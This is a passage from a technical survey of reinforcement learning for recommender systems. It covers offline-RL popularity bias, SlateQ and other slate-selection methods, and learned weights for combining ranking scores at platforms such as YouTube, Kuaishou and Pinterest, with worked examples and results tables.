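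Offline methods are therefore cautious about items with little data. Some keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy, and others lower the estimated value of actions that the log rarely contains. *A General Offline Reinforcement Learning Framework for Interactive Recommendation* (2023) combines a policy that learns from a critic with five such techniques. YouTube's weight cap is a mild version of this, since it limits how far a few lucky results can move the policy.

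This caution has a drawback that matters more in recommendation than in robotics or games. The items with the most data are the ones earlier recommenders showed most, so a cautious policy tends to recommend what was already popular. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, studied this as a case of the Matthew effect, in which popular items become more popular. They trained a model to predict users' rewards, then trained a policy against that model, subtracting a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the prediction was uncertain. As they strengthened the penalty, more of the recommendations came from the dominant categories, the most popular ones that together cover 80% of the items in the training data.

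To find out whether this repetition matters to users, Gao and colleagues looked at two large logs, one of short videos and one of music. In nearly every group of similarly active users, people whose viewing or listening was more repetitive were less likely to return the next day. Comparing similarly active users removes one obvious source of bias, but the data are still observational, and someone who is losing interest in an app might also browse it less widely.

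Their remedy adds a second term to the reward:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ₁ × uncertainty + λ₂ × entropy.

The entropy term is high in situations where the old recommenders showed many different items and low where they repeatedly showed the same few. It depends on the user's situation and not directly on the next item, so it affects the choice of item through the situations that follow. Over many steps, the policy learns to choose items that lead to situations where the log is varied and gives a less one-sided picture of the user's tastes.

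Gao and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. The simulation was based on a dataset in which 1,411 people each rated the same 3,327 short videos, with viewing time serving as the rating. The three methods below use the same reward model but make different adjustments.

| Adjustment to the predicted reward | Reward per item | Items before the user quits | Total reward | Share from dominant categories |
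|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 15.6 | 12.0 | 36% |
| Uncertainty penalty | 0.89 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 48% |
| Uncertainty penalty and entropy term | 0.77 | 26.7 | 20.5 | 38% |

As intended, the uncertainty penalty made each recommendation match the user's taste better. But sessions were shorter, so the total reward was slightly lower than without the penalty. Adding the entropy term removed the gain per item but more than doubled the length of the session. The uncertainty penalty alone would have ranked first on a myopic measure, but it ranks last on total reward.

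The size of the improvement depends on how the simulated users behave. They quit as soon as a category recurs within four recommendations, and no session lasts longer than 30 items. The quitting rule guarantees a reward for variety, but real viewers are often happy to watch two cooking videos in a row. On a second dataset, built from random recommendations to 27,285 users, the new method scored 11.9, compared with 10.9 for each of the other two, a difference of about one standard deviation. Gao and colleagues tested none of these policies on live traffic.

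## Choosing a whole slate at once

The recommenders described so far value items one at a time, but a person who opens a homepage sees several competing items together. An eye-catching video can draw clicks away from a better one beside it. A recommender that takes this into account has to treat the whole slate as its action. With 1,000 candidates and ten ordered slots, there are about 9.6 × 10²⁹ possible slates, far too many to learn about each one separately.

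Ie and colleagues list three problems that follow from this number. A system can't explore, because it will never show most slates even once to a given kind of user. It can't easily generalise, because the result of showing one slate reveals little about another that shares only a few of its items. It also can't compare every slate to find the best one. Q-learning needs the best next slate for every training example, and a live service often has only tens of milliseconds to fill a page.

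### How a user picks from a slate

Their solution, SlateQ, relies on a choice model, which gives the probability that a user picks each item on a slate. The one they mainly use gives every item i a weight v_i for its appeal to this user. It also includes a "null item" with weight v_0, which stands for picking nothing. The probability of picking item i from slate A is then

P(i | s, A) = v_i / (v_0 + Σ v_j),

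where the sum runs over the items on the slate. If each weight is the exponential of a utility score, this is the conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics for studying consumer choice. Platforms already predict clicks, so they can take the weights from an existing model. The order of the items makes no difference here, and each added item takes picks from all the others in proportion to their weights.

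In the cascade model, by contrast, the user reads from the top and stops at the first item that appeals enough. The chance of picking the third item is the chance of passing over the first two, multiplied by the chance of picking the third once the user looks at it. An item's chance of being picked therefore doesn't depend on the items below it.

### Splitting a slate's value into item values

SlateQ calculates the long-term value of a slate from the long-term values of its items, under two assumptions. The first is that a user consumes only one item from each slate, where choosing nothing counts as consuming a null item. The second is that the reward and the user's next state depend only on the item consumed, not on the rest of the slate. Ie and colleagues consider the first assumption valid for YouTube because a person can watch only one video at a time. If a user returns to the same page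 for another video, the logs record a new choice in a new state.

Let Q(s, i) be the long-term value of item i once the user has picked it:

Q(s, i) = R(s, i) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, i) V(s′).

This value leaves out the chance that the user ignores the item, because the choice model supplies it. The value of showing the whole slate A is

Q(s, A) = R(s, A) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, A) V(s′).

Since the user consumes exactly one item, the slate's expected reward is the average of the rewards for its items, weighted by the probability of picking each one. The same holds for the probabilities of the next states. By the second assumption, the reward and next state for item i are the same on every slate that contains it, so they can be written as R(s, i) and P(s′ | s, i). Putting both averages into the equation and collecting the terms for each item gives

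Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) × [R(s, i) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, i) V(s′)] = Σ P(i | s, A) × Q(s, i).

With 1,000 candidates, the system now has to learn 1,000 values for each user state instead of 10³⁰.

In an invented example, a slate has two slots to fill from three items. Item A has a weight of 4 and a value of 2, so it is appealing but brings little in the long run. Item B has a weight of 1 and a value of 10, and item C has a weight of 1 and a value of 6. The null item has a weight of 1 and a value of 0.

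| Slate | Chance of each pick | Value of the slate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 4/6, B 1/6, nothing 1/6 | 3.00 |
| A and C | A 4/6, C 1/6, nothing 1/6 | 2.33 |
| B and C | B 1/3, C 1/3, nothing 1/3 | 5.33 |

The user picks nothing from the best slate a third of the time, compared with a sixth of the time for the others, but when she does pick something, it is worth much more.

### Learning the item values

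After a user consumes item i, earns reward r and arrives in state s′, where the system shows slate A′, SlateQ moves Q(s, i) part of the way towards

r + γ Σ P(j | s′, A′) Q(s′, j),

where the sum runs over the items j on A′. This is the Sarsa version. The Q-learning version replaces A′ with the most valuable slate available in s′.

Suppose the reward is 2, γ is 0.9 and the next state is the one in the table. If the system showed A and B in that state, Sarsa's target would be 2 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 4.7. Q-learning's target would be 2 + 0.9 × 5.33 = 6.8, whichever slate the system showed. Both targets average over everything the user might pick next instead of using only the item she picked, which makes them less noisy. Ie and colleagues show that both versions converge to the correct slate values under the usual conditions if the assumptions hold, the choice model is right and users pick every item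 often enough in every state.

### Finding the best slate

Once the system has the item values, it still has to choose k items. Retailers face the same problem when they decide which products to stock, because customers choose by appeal while the retailer cares about profit.

Under this formula, adding an item makes the slate's value a weighted average of its old value and the new item's Q, so the addition helps only if that Q is higher than the old value. In the example, B alone is worth 5. Adding A, with a Q of 2, lowers the value to 3, while adding C instead, with a Q of 6, raises it to 5.33.

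Top-k, the method that needs the least computation, ranks items by v × Q and takes the first k. The scores are 10 for B, 8 for A and 6 for C, so top-k shows A and B, a slate worth 3.00. Greedy selection fills one slot at a time and recalculates the value of the slate with each possible addition. It starts with B, which is worth 5 alone, compared with 3 for C and 1.6 for A. It then adds C, which gives the best slate.

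Greedy selection can also miss the best slate, as a counterexample from Ie and colleagues shows. One item has a weight of 2 and a value of 0.8, two others each have a weight of 1 and a value of 1, and the null item is as before. Greedy selection starts with the first item, which is worth 0.53 alone while each of the others is worth 0.50, and ends with a two-item slate worth 0.65. The other two items together are worth 0.67. The loss is small here, but Ie and colleagues have no proof that it is always small, and they show that the loss from top-k selection can be arbitrarily large.

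The exact method uses a variable x_i that is 1 if item i is on the slate and 0 if not, and maximises

Σ x_i v_i Q_i / (v_0 + Σ x_i v_i), with Σ x_i = k.

Allowing x_i to take any value between 0 and 1 does not change the answer, because some best solution always consists of zeros and ones. The fraction is still awkward, so the method defines t as 1 / (v_0 + Σ x_i v_i) and y_i as x_i × t. The problem becomes

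maximise Σ y_i v_i Q_i, with t v_0 + Σ y_i v_i = 1, Σ y_i = k t and 0 ≤ y_i ≤ t.

This version uses only weighted sums of its variables, so it is a linear program, which standard software can solve in time polynomial in the number of items. In the example, the solution is t = 1/3, with y equal to 1/3 for B and C and 0 for A. The program stays small because the ranker receives only the candidates that earlier stages fetched.

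### Results on simulated users

Ie and colleagues first tested SlateQ on simulated users who picked documents by topic and learned a document's quality only by consuming it. At each step the system chose three documents out of ten. Each user started with 200 units of time, and better documents used up less of it. A document of quality −3 used about 7.2 units, one of quality 0 (somewhat better than average) used 4, and one of quality 3 used about 0.8. Consuming a document also shifted the user's interest in its topic, usually strengthening an existing interest or dislike. A recommender could therefore lengthen sessions by steering users towards topics with better documents.

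| Recommender | How it builds the slate | Average return per session | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | 159.2 | −0.59 |
| Myopic | Top-k | 166.3 | −0.54 |
| Myopic | Greedy | 166.3 | −0.55 |
| SlateQ with Sarsa | Top-k | 168.4 | −0.49 |
| SlateQ with Sarsa | Greedy | 172.1 | −0.39 |
| SlateQ with Q-learning | Top-k | 169.0 | −0.49 |
| SlateQ with Q-learning | Greedy | 173.8 | −0.34 |
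| SlateQ with Q-learning | Linear program | 174.6 | −0.31 |

The Q-learning rows used the linear program during training. The best version beat the myopic recommender by 5%, and its gain over random slates was about twice as large. Much of this gain came from how the system built slates from the item values. For the same trained model, moving from top-k to greedy selection added 4.8 points, while moving from greedy to the exact solution added only 0.8. The myopic recommender gained nothing from greedy selection, probably because all documents had the same length and so gave the same immediate reward, which made the most appealing slate the best one.

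A separate run compared SlateQ with ordinary Q-learning that treated every slate as a single action. Choosing 3 topics out of 20 gives 1,140 possible slates, few enough to make this feasible. Whole-slate Q-learning averaged 164.2, against 170.7 for SlateQ with Sarsa and top-k and 160.6 for random slates, and took about six times as long to train as SlateQ. Its recommendations were of slightly higher quality than SlateQ's but suited users' interests less well. In theory, whole-slate Q-learning finds the best policy if it explores enough, but even 1,140 actions were too many for the amount of training it received.

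Small gaps in these tables deserve little weight, because SlateQ with Sarsa and top-k scored 168.4 in the first run and 170.7 in the second, a difference about as large as its lead over the myopic recommender in the first run. There is some independent support for SlateQ's advantage over whole-slate learning. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Adapting to Dynamic User Preferences in Recommendation Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pantea (2022) found SlateQ 10.57% ahead with simulated users whose tastes shifted, but both methods behaved myopically with a moderate discount factor.

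Ie and colleagues also tested SlateQ with a wrong choice model. Their simulated users followed a cascade, with attention falling by 35% at each position, but SlateQ still used a model in which users compared all the items at once. Random slates averaged 159.9, the myopic recommender 163.6, and the SlateQ versions between 166.5 and 167.6, so SlateQ still led the myopic recommender by 2%. Sarsa scored only 0.3 points higher than Q-learning when both used top-k throughout. The researchers took this as a sign that Sarsa is more robust to a wrong choice model, because it uses the model for less of its training. The test did not check SlateQ's two main assumptions, because users still consumed one document at a time and only that document affected them.

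In the simulator used for all three tests, better documents always lengthened sessions, so a system that maximised engagement also raised quality. The results therefore can't show what SlateQ would do if some poor documents kept people watching.

### The YouTube homepage test

In 2019 Ie and colleagues reported a three-week live test on YouTube's homepage, with a small share of users. The control was the production ranker, which scored videos by expected immediate engagement and other predictions, such as clicks. The test system had the same neural network structure, inputs and other predictions, but it replaced immediate engagement with long-term engagement, which it learned to predict with Sarsa from pairs of consecutive homepage visits.

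The main difference between the groups was whether the engagement score accounted for future engagement, so this test is more informative about the horizon than the tests of YouTube's candidate generator, which never varied it. Users of the test system spent significantly more time per session, and the advantage persisted through the three weeks.

The test provides less evidence about how to choose slates. Both the system and the control used top-k, the weakest way of building slates in the simulations. The system was in effect still an item ranker that scored each video by v × Q, and the choice model mattered mainly for computing the training targets. Although their choice model ignores order, Ie and colleagues also sorted the videos by this score, because people scroll through the homepage and may see only the top. Roughly 95% of engagement came from the first three positions. The test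 group engaged more with videos in the higher positions than the control group did, which Ie and colleagues took as evidence that top-k works reasonably well on YouTube.

They plotted the percentage gain over time but gave no figure for it in the text. They also didn't disclose the share of users in the test or how heavily the long-term score was weighted against the other predictions. Readers therefore can't tell how large the benefit was or what time horizon was behind it. They reported engagement time but not return visits or user satisfaction, so the test doesn't show whether the longer sessions were better.

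### When the assumptions fail

People often consume several items from one slate, such as most of a playlist or three products from one page. With a correction, SlateQ can handle multiple picks if the user decides on each item independently, but items in a bundle usually affect each other. The second assumption fails if items that the user does not pick still change her state. A page of lurid thumbnails might put her off the service even if she ignores them, and a trailer that plays automatically might make her curious about a series. Ie and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and considered the assumption a reasonable simplification.

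Other methods can capture such effects because they learn the value of the whole slate directly. Sunehag, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Attention for Slate Markov Decision Processes*, introduced the slate-MDP, in which the system offers a slate and the environment determines which action occurs. That action may not be on the slate, since the user can ignore every recommendation.

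Their Q-network takes the user's state and the features of all the items on the slate as input, so it can learn without a programmed rule that variety can raise a slate's value or that one item takes clicks from another. It builds a slate one slot at a time and scores each candidate for the current slot by filling all the remaining slots with copies of it and estimating the value of the resulting slate. In tests built from a real recommender's data, with 835 to 13,138 items, this method did much better than learning item values separately and showing the top ones. The simpler system kept adding popular items of low value that drew users away from its best pick, as item A does in the example above.

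The drawback is computing time, because with 1,000 candidates and ten slots, the network has to evaluate 10,000 slates to fill one page. Sunehag and colleagues reduced this number by training a second network to pick out a promising region of the item space, then evaluating only the 10% of candidates nearest to it. This worked almost as well as evaluating all of them.

They also proved that filling slots one at a time achieves at least 63% of the best possible value under two conditions. Users must look at items in order, so that later items can't affect earlier ones, and it must always be better for the user to pick something from the slate than to ignore it. The first condition excludes users who compare items side by side, for whom adding an item can lower the slate's value. Later critics pointed out that the second implies that a recommendation with a higher risk of being ignored now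 is never worth making, which partly defeats the purpose of planning ahead.

A system that learns over whole slates can still favor short-term rewards. In the environment with 13,138 items, the system at first did only as well as the best myopic policy, though far better policies existed. In a test with one item per slate, it found some of these better policies after Sunehag and colleagues raised the training rewards to a power above 1. This exaggerated the large rewards and made the system more willing to take several steps to reach one.

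### Pages and compressed slates

Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Page-wise Recommendations*, designed a recommender for shopping pages with five rows and two columns. An actor proposes a page, and a critic estimates its long-term value. The actor outputs ten lists of numbers, one for each position, and the system fills each position with the product whose description is closest to that list, skipping products already on the page. The actor and critic both process the page the way image-recognition networks process a picture, so they can learn which products work well side by side. The reward adds 1 for each click and 5 for each purchase on the page, so a user may pick any number of products.

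In a simulator, ordinary reinforcement learning methods matched a myopic recommender in sessions of 10 pages and clearly beat it in sessions of 50, and the page-wise system did better still. Zhao and colleagues also had each system reorder the products that users had already seen in a log of a million shopping sessions. Removing the image-style layers that process the page reduced mean average precision from 0.138 to 0.122, so the layout helped predict clicks and purchases. But reordering a log can't show how users would have responded to different pages, and the system was not tested live. The design also assumes little about how users choose, so it has to learn the effect of each combination from data. Ie and colleagues objected that this does not solve the problem of the huge number of slates.

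In *Generative Slate Recommendation with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues shrank the action space instead. They trained a variational auto-encoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers and reconstructs it, on logged slates and the clicks they received. Each ten-item slate became a point with at most a few dozen coordinates, and slates with similar items and clicks ended up near each other. A reinforcement learning agent then chose a point, and the network's decoder turned it into a slate.

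*Beyond Greedy Ranking* (Jiang, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) had already used a similar network to generate whole slates that matched a desired user response, but it had no agent that planned across visits.

Deffayet and colleagues compared their method, GeMS, with several others on simulated users who could click any number of items on each of 100 successive slates. If five of a user's last ten clicks were on the same topic, that topic lost its appeal for the next five slates. The table gives average clicks per user for three kinds of browsing, in the version of the simulator where items had a narrow focus.

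| Method | Reads from the top | Reads from either end | Either end, and dislikes repetitive slates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant items every time | 108 | 102 | 85 |
| SlateQ with top-k, given the true click model | 207 | 203 | 119 |
| REINFORCE, choosing items separately | 248 | 234 | 249 |
| Items closest to a chosen point, with learned item descriptions | 254 | 233 | 242 |
| GeMS | 305 | 243 | 254 |
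| Items closest to a chosen point, with true item descriptions | 429 | 384 | 386 |

The first row is a myopic recommender with perfect knowledge of users' tastes, and all the other methods in the table beat it. Another method, not in the table and based on the work of Sunehag and colleagues, also planned ahead but did slightly worse than the myopic recommender in the first two kinds of browsing. GeMS averaged 305 clicks with γ at 0.8 and 194 with γ at 0. The benefit of a longer horizon is therefore large in this simulator, but the simulator was designed so that users get bored, as in the simulations by Gao and colleagues.

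SlateQ did poorly even though it had information that a real system would lack. Deffayet and colleagues suggest that this may be due to its single-click assumption and its approximate way of building slates. They used its top-k version to save computing time, but that version lost most of SlateQ's advantage in the simulations by Ie and colleagues. The comparison therefore does not show how well the full method would do with several clicks per slate.

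GeMS had the best average among the methods without privileged information in all six versions of the simulator, but its lead was statistically significant in only three. In the last row, a method that had the simulator's true item descriptions beat GeMS by a wide margin by showing the ten items nearest to a chosen point. This suggests that good item descriptions can matter more than a sophisticated model of slates.

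GeMS is more flexible, but it also depends more on its data. Because the decoder learns from logged slates, it is unlikely to produce good slates of a kind missing from the log. The training log was also unusually favourable, since a perfectly informed recommender had chosen about half of the items in it. Once the decoder was trained, the agent practised on 100,000 simulated users. Deffayet and colleagues note that training this way on real users would be too expensive and risky, and they left training the agent entirely from logs to later work.

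### Sampling good slates instead of always showing the best

The methods above mostly look for the single best slate. *Generative Flow Network for Listwise Recommendation* (2023) instead uses a generative flow network, which builds an object in steps and learns to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its reward (*Process-Supervised LLM Recommenders via Flow-guided Tuning*, 2025). For a slate, each step can add one item.

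With the invented items A, B and C and the slate values as rewards, such a network would show B with C 50% of the time, A with B 28% of the time, and A with C 22% of the time. Users would see more variety, and the log would contain responses to every slate, which makes later off-policy learning easier. But the average value would be about 4.0, compared with 5.33 from always showing the best slate.

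The steps in a flow network are steps in building one slate, not successive visits by a user. The network accounts for long-term value only if the reward for the finished slate includes the user's later behaviour, for instance if the reward is a Q-value like SlateQ's.

*GFlowGR* (2025) applies flow networks to recommenders that generate suggestions the way a language model generates text. It trains the model on items that users clicked, items they saw and ignored, and items they never saw, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses one clicked item at a time. This brings training closer to how the system is used, since it recommends a set of items. However, clicks and ignored items record only the response to the current recommendations, so designers would still need to include an estimate of long-term value in the reward to optimise for later visits as well.

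## Learning the weights that combine ranking scores

A learner's action can also be much smaller than an item or a slate. In a ranker like X's, which scores each candidate by a weighted sum of predicted responses, the learner can leave the prediction models unchanged and output only the weights, as a new short vector of numbers for each user and request.

The shopping platform Shopee ranks products with a formula of this kind, which *OneRank* (2026) gives as

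score = a × P(click) × P(purchase) × price + b × P(click) × ad revenue + c × relevance.

Shopee tunes a, b and c to balance user experience against business goals. Platforms often find such coefficients with an automated search that tries many settings and keeps the best, but every user then gets the same setting, whether they are browsing or about to buy.

### From the user's state to a ranked list

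*xMTF* (Cao, Zhang et al., 2025) describes the loop that Kuaishou runs each time a user requests more videos. The system summarises the user's profile, history and current situation as a state s. An actor network turns the state into a vector of weights, a = μ(s), usually with one weight for each predicted response. The formula uses these weights to score every candidate, and the app shows the videos with the highest scores. The user's behaviour gives a reward r, such as watch time, and the user then leaves or makes another request in a new state s′.

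A second network, the critic, estimates Q(s, a), the long-term value of using the weights a in state s. Training moves this estimate towards

r + γ Q(s′, μ(s′)),

which is a bootstrapped target that assumes the actor will also set the weights for the next request. The system then improves the actor with the deterministic policy gradient, which changes the actor's parameters in the direction

∇μ(s) × ∇ₐQ(s, a), at a = μ(s).

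The first factor is the change in each weight for a small change in the actor's parameters. The second is the change in estimated value for a small change in each weight. Suppose the actor gives a user a weight of 1.0 for watch time and 0.5 for likes, and the critic estimates that slightly lowering the watch-time weight and slightly raising the like weight would increase long-term value. The update might change the actor's weights to 0.98 and 0.53 for users in similar states (the numbers are invented).

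The critic also gives the actor a gradient to follow, which the sorted list can't provide. A small change in a weight usually leaves the order of the videos unchanged, until two videos abruptly swap places. The critic averages over many requests, so its estimate changes smoothly with the weights.

### What weights can and cannot change

This design suits production systems. The critic has to learn the value of a handful of weights instead of millions of videos. The platform keeps its prediction models, and the actor runs once per request however many candidates there are. New videos need no special treatment because the weights apply to any video the predictors can score. Engineers can also limit the range of each weight. The Kuaishou system that Cai and colleagues built to shorten the time before users return sets eight weights, each between 0 and 4.

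However, the learner can only choose among the rankings that the formula can produce. An invented example with two predictions shows this limit.

| Video | P(long view) | P(like) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Video D is behind A on both predictions, so no positive weights can put it ahead of A. If D is the first episode of a series that would bring the user back for weeks, the critic may learn that some states lead to more visits. But the actor cannot rank D above A unless some predictor, such as a model that predicts return visits, scores D higher than A.

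No other video beats video C on both predictions, but a weighted sum never ranks C first because its score is always below the average of A's and B's. If the formula adds logarithms of the predictions instead, equal weights put C first, since 0.45 × 0.45 is larger than 0.9 × 0.1. The ranking therefore depends on the formula as well as the weights.

### Weights the log has never seen

Limiting the range of the weights does not remove the difficulties of learning from logs. In *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022), Zhang, Qi and colleagues at Tencent trained an actor to set 12 weights for a short-video app. When they used TD3, a standard actor-critic method, the critic overestimated the value of weights that were rare in the log, and the actor chose weights at the extremes of the permitted range. The estimated values grew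 exponentially early in training and never settled. Zhang and colleagues judged that this version could seriously harm users' experience and never deployed it.

Their remedy keeps the weights close to logged ones. One network generates several weight vectors similar to those logged for similar users, another adjusts each weight by at most 0.15, and the system uses the vector with the highest critic score. To keep the log varied, the system gives some users random weights and others the current best weights plus noise.

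In a month-long A/B test, this method raised daily time in the app by 2.2% and the share of videos with a positive interaction, such as a like, by 9.1%. The control used a single set of weights for everyone, so some of the gain may come from personalisation rather than planning ahead. A personalised method that optimised only immediate satisfaction gained about 0.4% on both measures, which suggests that planning ahead helped. However, that method also used a simpler network and a different training algorithm.

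The horizon was short. Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.95, which would give an effective horizon of 20 requests, but they counted rewards up to the end of the session, and sessions in their dataset average only 3.6 interactions.

Zhang and colleagues' results also show the difference between the weights in the ranking formula, which are the action, and the weights in the reward, which people still set to define the goal. When they increased the reward for interactions, time in the app rose by 2.55% over the control, compared with 2.25% when they increased the reward for viewing time itself. They suggest that likes and shares are rare but strong signs of what people want.

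### Watch time with floors under other responses

A platform may want more watch time but not at any cost in likes, shares and comments. Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, expressed this wish as a constrained MDP. The policy should maximise the long-term value of watch time, V₁, while the long-term value of every other response i stays above a floor:

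maximise V₁, with Vᵢ ≥ Cᵢ for each other response i.

The usual approach adds all the responses into one reward, with a multiplier for each constraint. This works poorly because a single critic mostly learns about watch time. Every view produces some watch time, whereas in Kuaishou's public dataset only 1.6% of views led to a like and 0.24% to a comment. Cai and colleagues therefore trained a separate critic for each kind of response, which also lets each have its own discount factor. In an earlier version of the work, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Zhan and colleagues, 2022), discount factors of 0.95 for watch time and 0 for interactions worked best, which means the method counted future watch time but only immediate shares and comments.

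The method has two stages. Stage one trains a policy for each of the other responses, for instance one that tries only to get interactions. Stage two trains the watch-time policy under the condition that it stays close to the policies from stage one. With a single auxiliary policy π₂, the best solution is

π(a | s) ∝ π₂(a | s) × exp(A / λ),

where A is the advantage of the action in watch time and λ sets the strength of the constraint.

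Suppose the interaction policy shows video X 80% of the time and video Y 20%, and Y has an advantage one unit higher than X in watch time. With λ = 10, the final policy shows X 78% of the time. With λ = 1 the figure is 60%, and with λ = 0.25 it is 7%. (The numbers are invented.)

Cai and colleagues found it hard in practice to set the floors Cᵢ, so they left them out of the solution and fixed λ by hand. The method makes the policy resemble one that is good at getting interactions, but it does not check whether the number of interactions stays above any floor.

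In the offline test, the action was to choose one of the 150 most-viewed videos in the dataset. Cai and colleagues used capped importance weights to estimate each policy's results from the log.

| Policy | Watch time | Likes per 100 views | Comments per 1,000 | "Hate" responses per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the logged policy | 12.85 | 1.23 | 3.23 | 2.30 |
| One critic for a combined reward | 13.07 | 1.39 | 3.63 | 2.95 |
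| Separate critics, combined when training the actor | 13.00 | 1.37 | 3.41 | 2.11 |
| Two-stage method | 13.14 | 1.46 | 3.73 | 1.87 |

The two-stage method did best on all four measures, but these are averages per recommendation, so they don't show whether sessions became longer. On another offline measure, the gain in watch time over imitation was only 0.39%, no better than the 0.41% from a model without reinforcement learning.

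In the live system, the actor output a vector of the user's predicted preferences for topics. The ranking function took the dot product of this vector and each video's vector, and the system showed the video with the highest score. This is also a weighted sum, but the weights apply to learned features of the video instead of predicted responses. The policy sampled its vector around a mean, so the team trained it using the probabilities of its actions instead of the deterministic policy gradient. The table gives the changes relative to the platform's usual ranking model.

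| Policy | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward | +0.31% | −0.71% | +0.15% | −1.31% |
| Stage one only (interactions) | +0.12% | +5.01% | +1.95% | −0.10% |
| Two-stage method | +0.38% | +3.38% | +1.73% | −0.62% |

On this platform, changes of about 0.1% in watch time and 1% in interactions are statistically significant. Stage two gave up about a third of the gain in shares for an extra 0.26 points of watch time. Comments fell under all three policies, which Cai and colleagues attribute to a natural trade-off with watch time. The reward may also have contributed, because it treated shares, downloads and comments as the same signal, so more shares could make up for fewer comments. Separate critics alone did not solve the problem, since a policy that combined two critics still lost 1.1% of shares in the 2022 live test. The researchers trained the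 models for a couple of days and measured them within a single day, which is too short to detect any effect on whether people came back.

### Replacing the formula

Cao and colleagues later compared the constrained method with others in a simulator built from Kuaishou data, this time with ranking weights as the action. The table shows average watch time per session in seconds over 20 trials. The standard deviations were 12 to 15 seconds.

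| Method | Weighted sum | Weighted sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights for everyone | 898 | 931 |
| Standard actor-critic (TD3) | 1,089 | 1,129 |
| Weights kept near logged ones (Zhang and colleagues) | 1,137 | 1,185 |
| Two-stage constrained method | 1,153 | 1,195 |

Changing the formula made a difference of 34 to 48 seconds, more than the gap between the last two methods. Cao and colleagues therefore replaced the formula with a sum of learned curves, one for each predicted response, that vary with the user's state. The curves have too many parameters to serve as actions, so reinforcement learning sets only one number per curve, which slightly adjusts its shape. Supervised training then fits the curves to reproduce the adjusted ranking.

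This method reached 1,280 seconds in the simulator. In a seven-day live test against Kuaishou's previous reinforcement learning system, which tuned the weights of a fixed formula, it raised daily watch time by 0.83%, comments by 2.4% and shares by 2.2%. Because the control also used reinforcement learning, this test isolates the effect of the formula better than a comparison with fixed weights would.

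Training pushes each curve to rise with its prediction, so video D from the example above still could not overtake A. Cao and colleagues want the curves to rise because a higher predicted response usually means a more satisfied user. When training did not encourage this, watch time in the simulator dropped to 733 seconds, lower than even with the fixed weights.

They also claim that a sum of such curves can represent any formula that rises with each prediction, but Shopee's formula is a counterexample. Suppose two products have the same click probability, but one has higher expected sales and the other has higher relevance. Shopee's formula may rank the first product higher when the click probability is high and the second higher when it is low. A sum of separate curves cannot reproduce this, because the shared click probability always adds the same amount to both scores.

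*UniRec* (2026) reports that total watch time rose by 0.68% and active users by 0.19% when Kuaishou replaced the modules that combine predictions at two stages of its pipeline.

### Pinterest's ad weights

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to ads on Pinterest. An ad's score is its expected revenue plus a weighted sum of predicted user responses, such as a click, a click that lasts more than 30 seconds, or a purchase. If the expected revenue is below a minimum, the reserve price, the score is zero.

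The state is the user's profile, their past activity, and the context of the request, such as the hour and the country. The action sets the weights and the reserve price. Yang and colleagues divided these numbers into three groups and allowed ten values for each, giving 1,000 possible actions. The reward is the estimated revenue plus a value for the user, calculated from predicted clicks and purchases, with different coefficients for different kinds of ad campaign. Because the reward uses predictions instead of the user's actual response, the learner gets no signal when a predictor is wrong.

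To collect data, the system chose uniformly at random among the 1,000 actions on at most 0.5% of requests. Yang and colleagues then trained the policy with REINFORCE, without a critic. An actor-critic method with the same actions and data failed their offline checks. They considered values hard to estimate because rewards vary so much.

Uniformly random data also make importance weights unnecessary, because every action was equally likely to be chosen. The live system uses the action with the highest probability.

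In the A/B test, the control used hand-tuned weights. Among the requests that the new system handled, the click rate rose by 9.7%, the rate of long clicks by 7.7% and the purchase rate by 1.3%, with no significant change in revenue. The learned weights differed between users in a plausible way. People who had often clicked on ads got a higher weight on clicks, a lower weight on purchases and a lower reserve price.

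Yang and colleagues also changed the reward and ran further live tests.

| Reward | Revenue | Click rate | Long-click rate | Purchase rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and user value, set by campaign type | −0.16% | +9.7% | +7.7% | +1.3% |
| Revenue only | +0.23% | −0.7% | −3.8% | −6.3% |
| Revenue and clicks, same coefficients for all campaigns | −1.29% | +11.0% | +11.4% | −1.1% |

The revenue-only reward slightly increased revenue but reduced engagement. The revenue gain could be noise, since it is about as small as the 0.16% change that was not significant in the main test, but the losses in long clicks and purchases are much larger. The reward coefficients that people chose thus determined who benefited.

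Yang and colleagues deliberately set γ to 0 in Pinterest's system, so it treats each request as a separate one-step problem. They left long-term rewards to future work. By Afsar and colleagues' definition, the system is a contextual bandit. It can't account for users who lose interest in ads after weeks of poor ones, and the A/B results don't show whether the additional clicks lasted.

*GRADE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also drops the critic, for product search in Kuaishou's marketplace. For each request, it draws a group of weight vectors and scores each with a reward that combines the user's clicks and purchases, model predictions and hand-written rules. It then makes the vectors that scored above the group's average more likely. In live tests, total orders rose by 1.6%. The method compares vectors within a single request and ignores later rewards. Including them would be difficult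 because the user sees the list from only one vector, so the log contains no later behaviour for the others. The system would have to estimate what would have followed, as a critic does.

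## Reinforcement learning in recommenders that generate items

Hong and colleagues tuned ranking weights by comparing a group of options for the same request. Developers now commonly use the same approach to train generative recommenders, which generate the next item as a short string of tokens, much as a language model generates the next word. One network can then replace both the candidate generator and the ranker. Kuaishou's OneRec is the best-known system of this kind, and its developers credit reinforcement learning with part of its success.

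### Items as short codes

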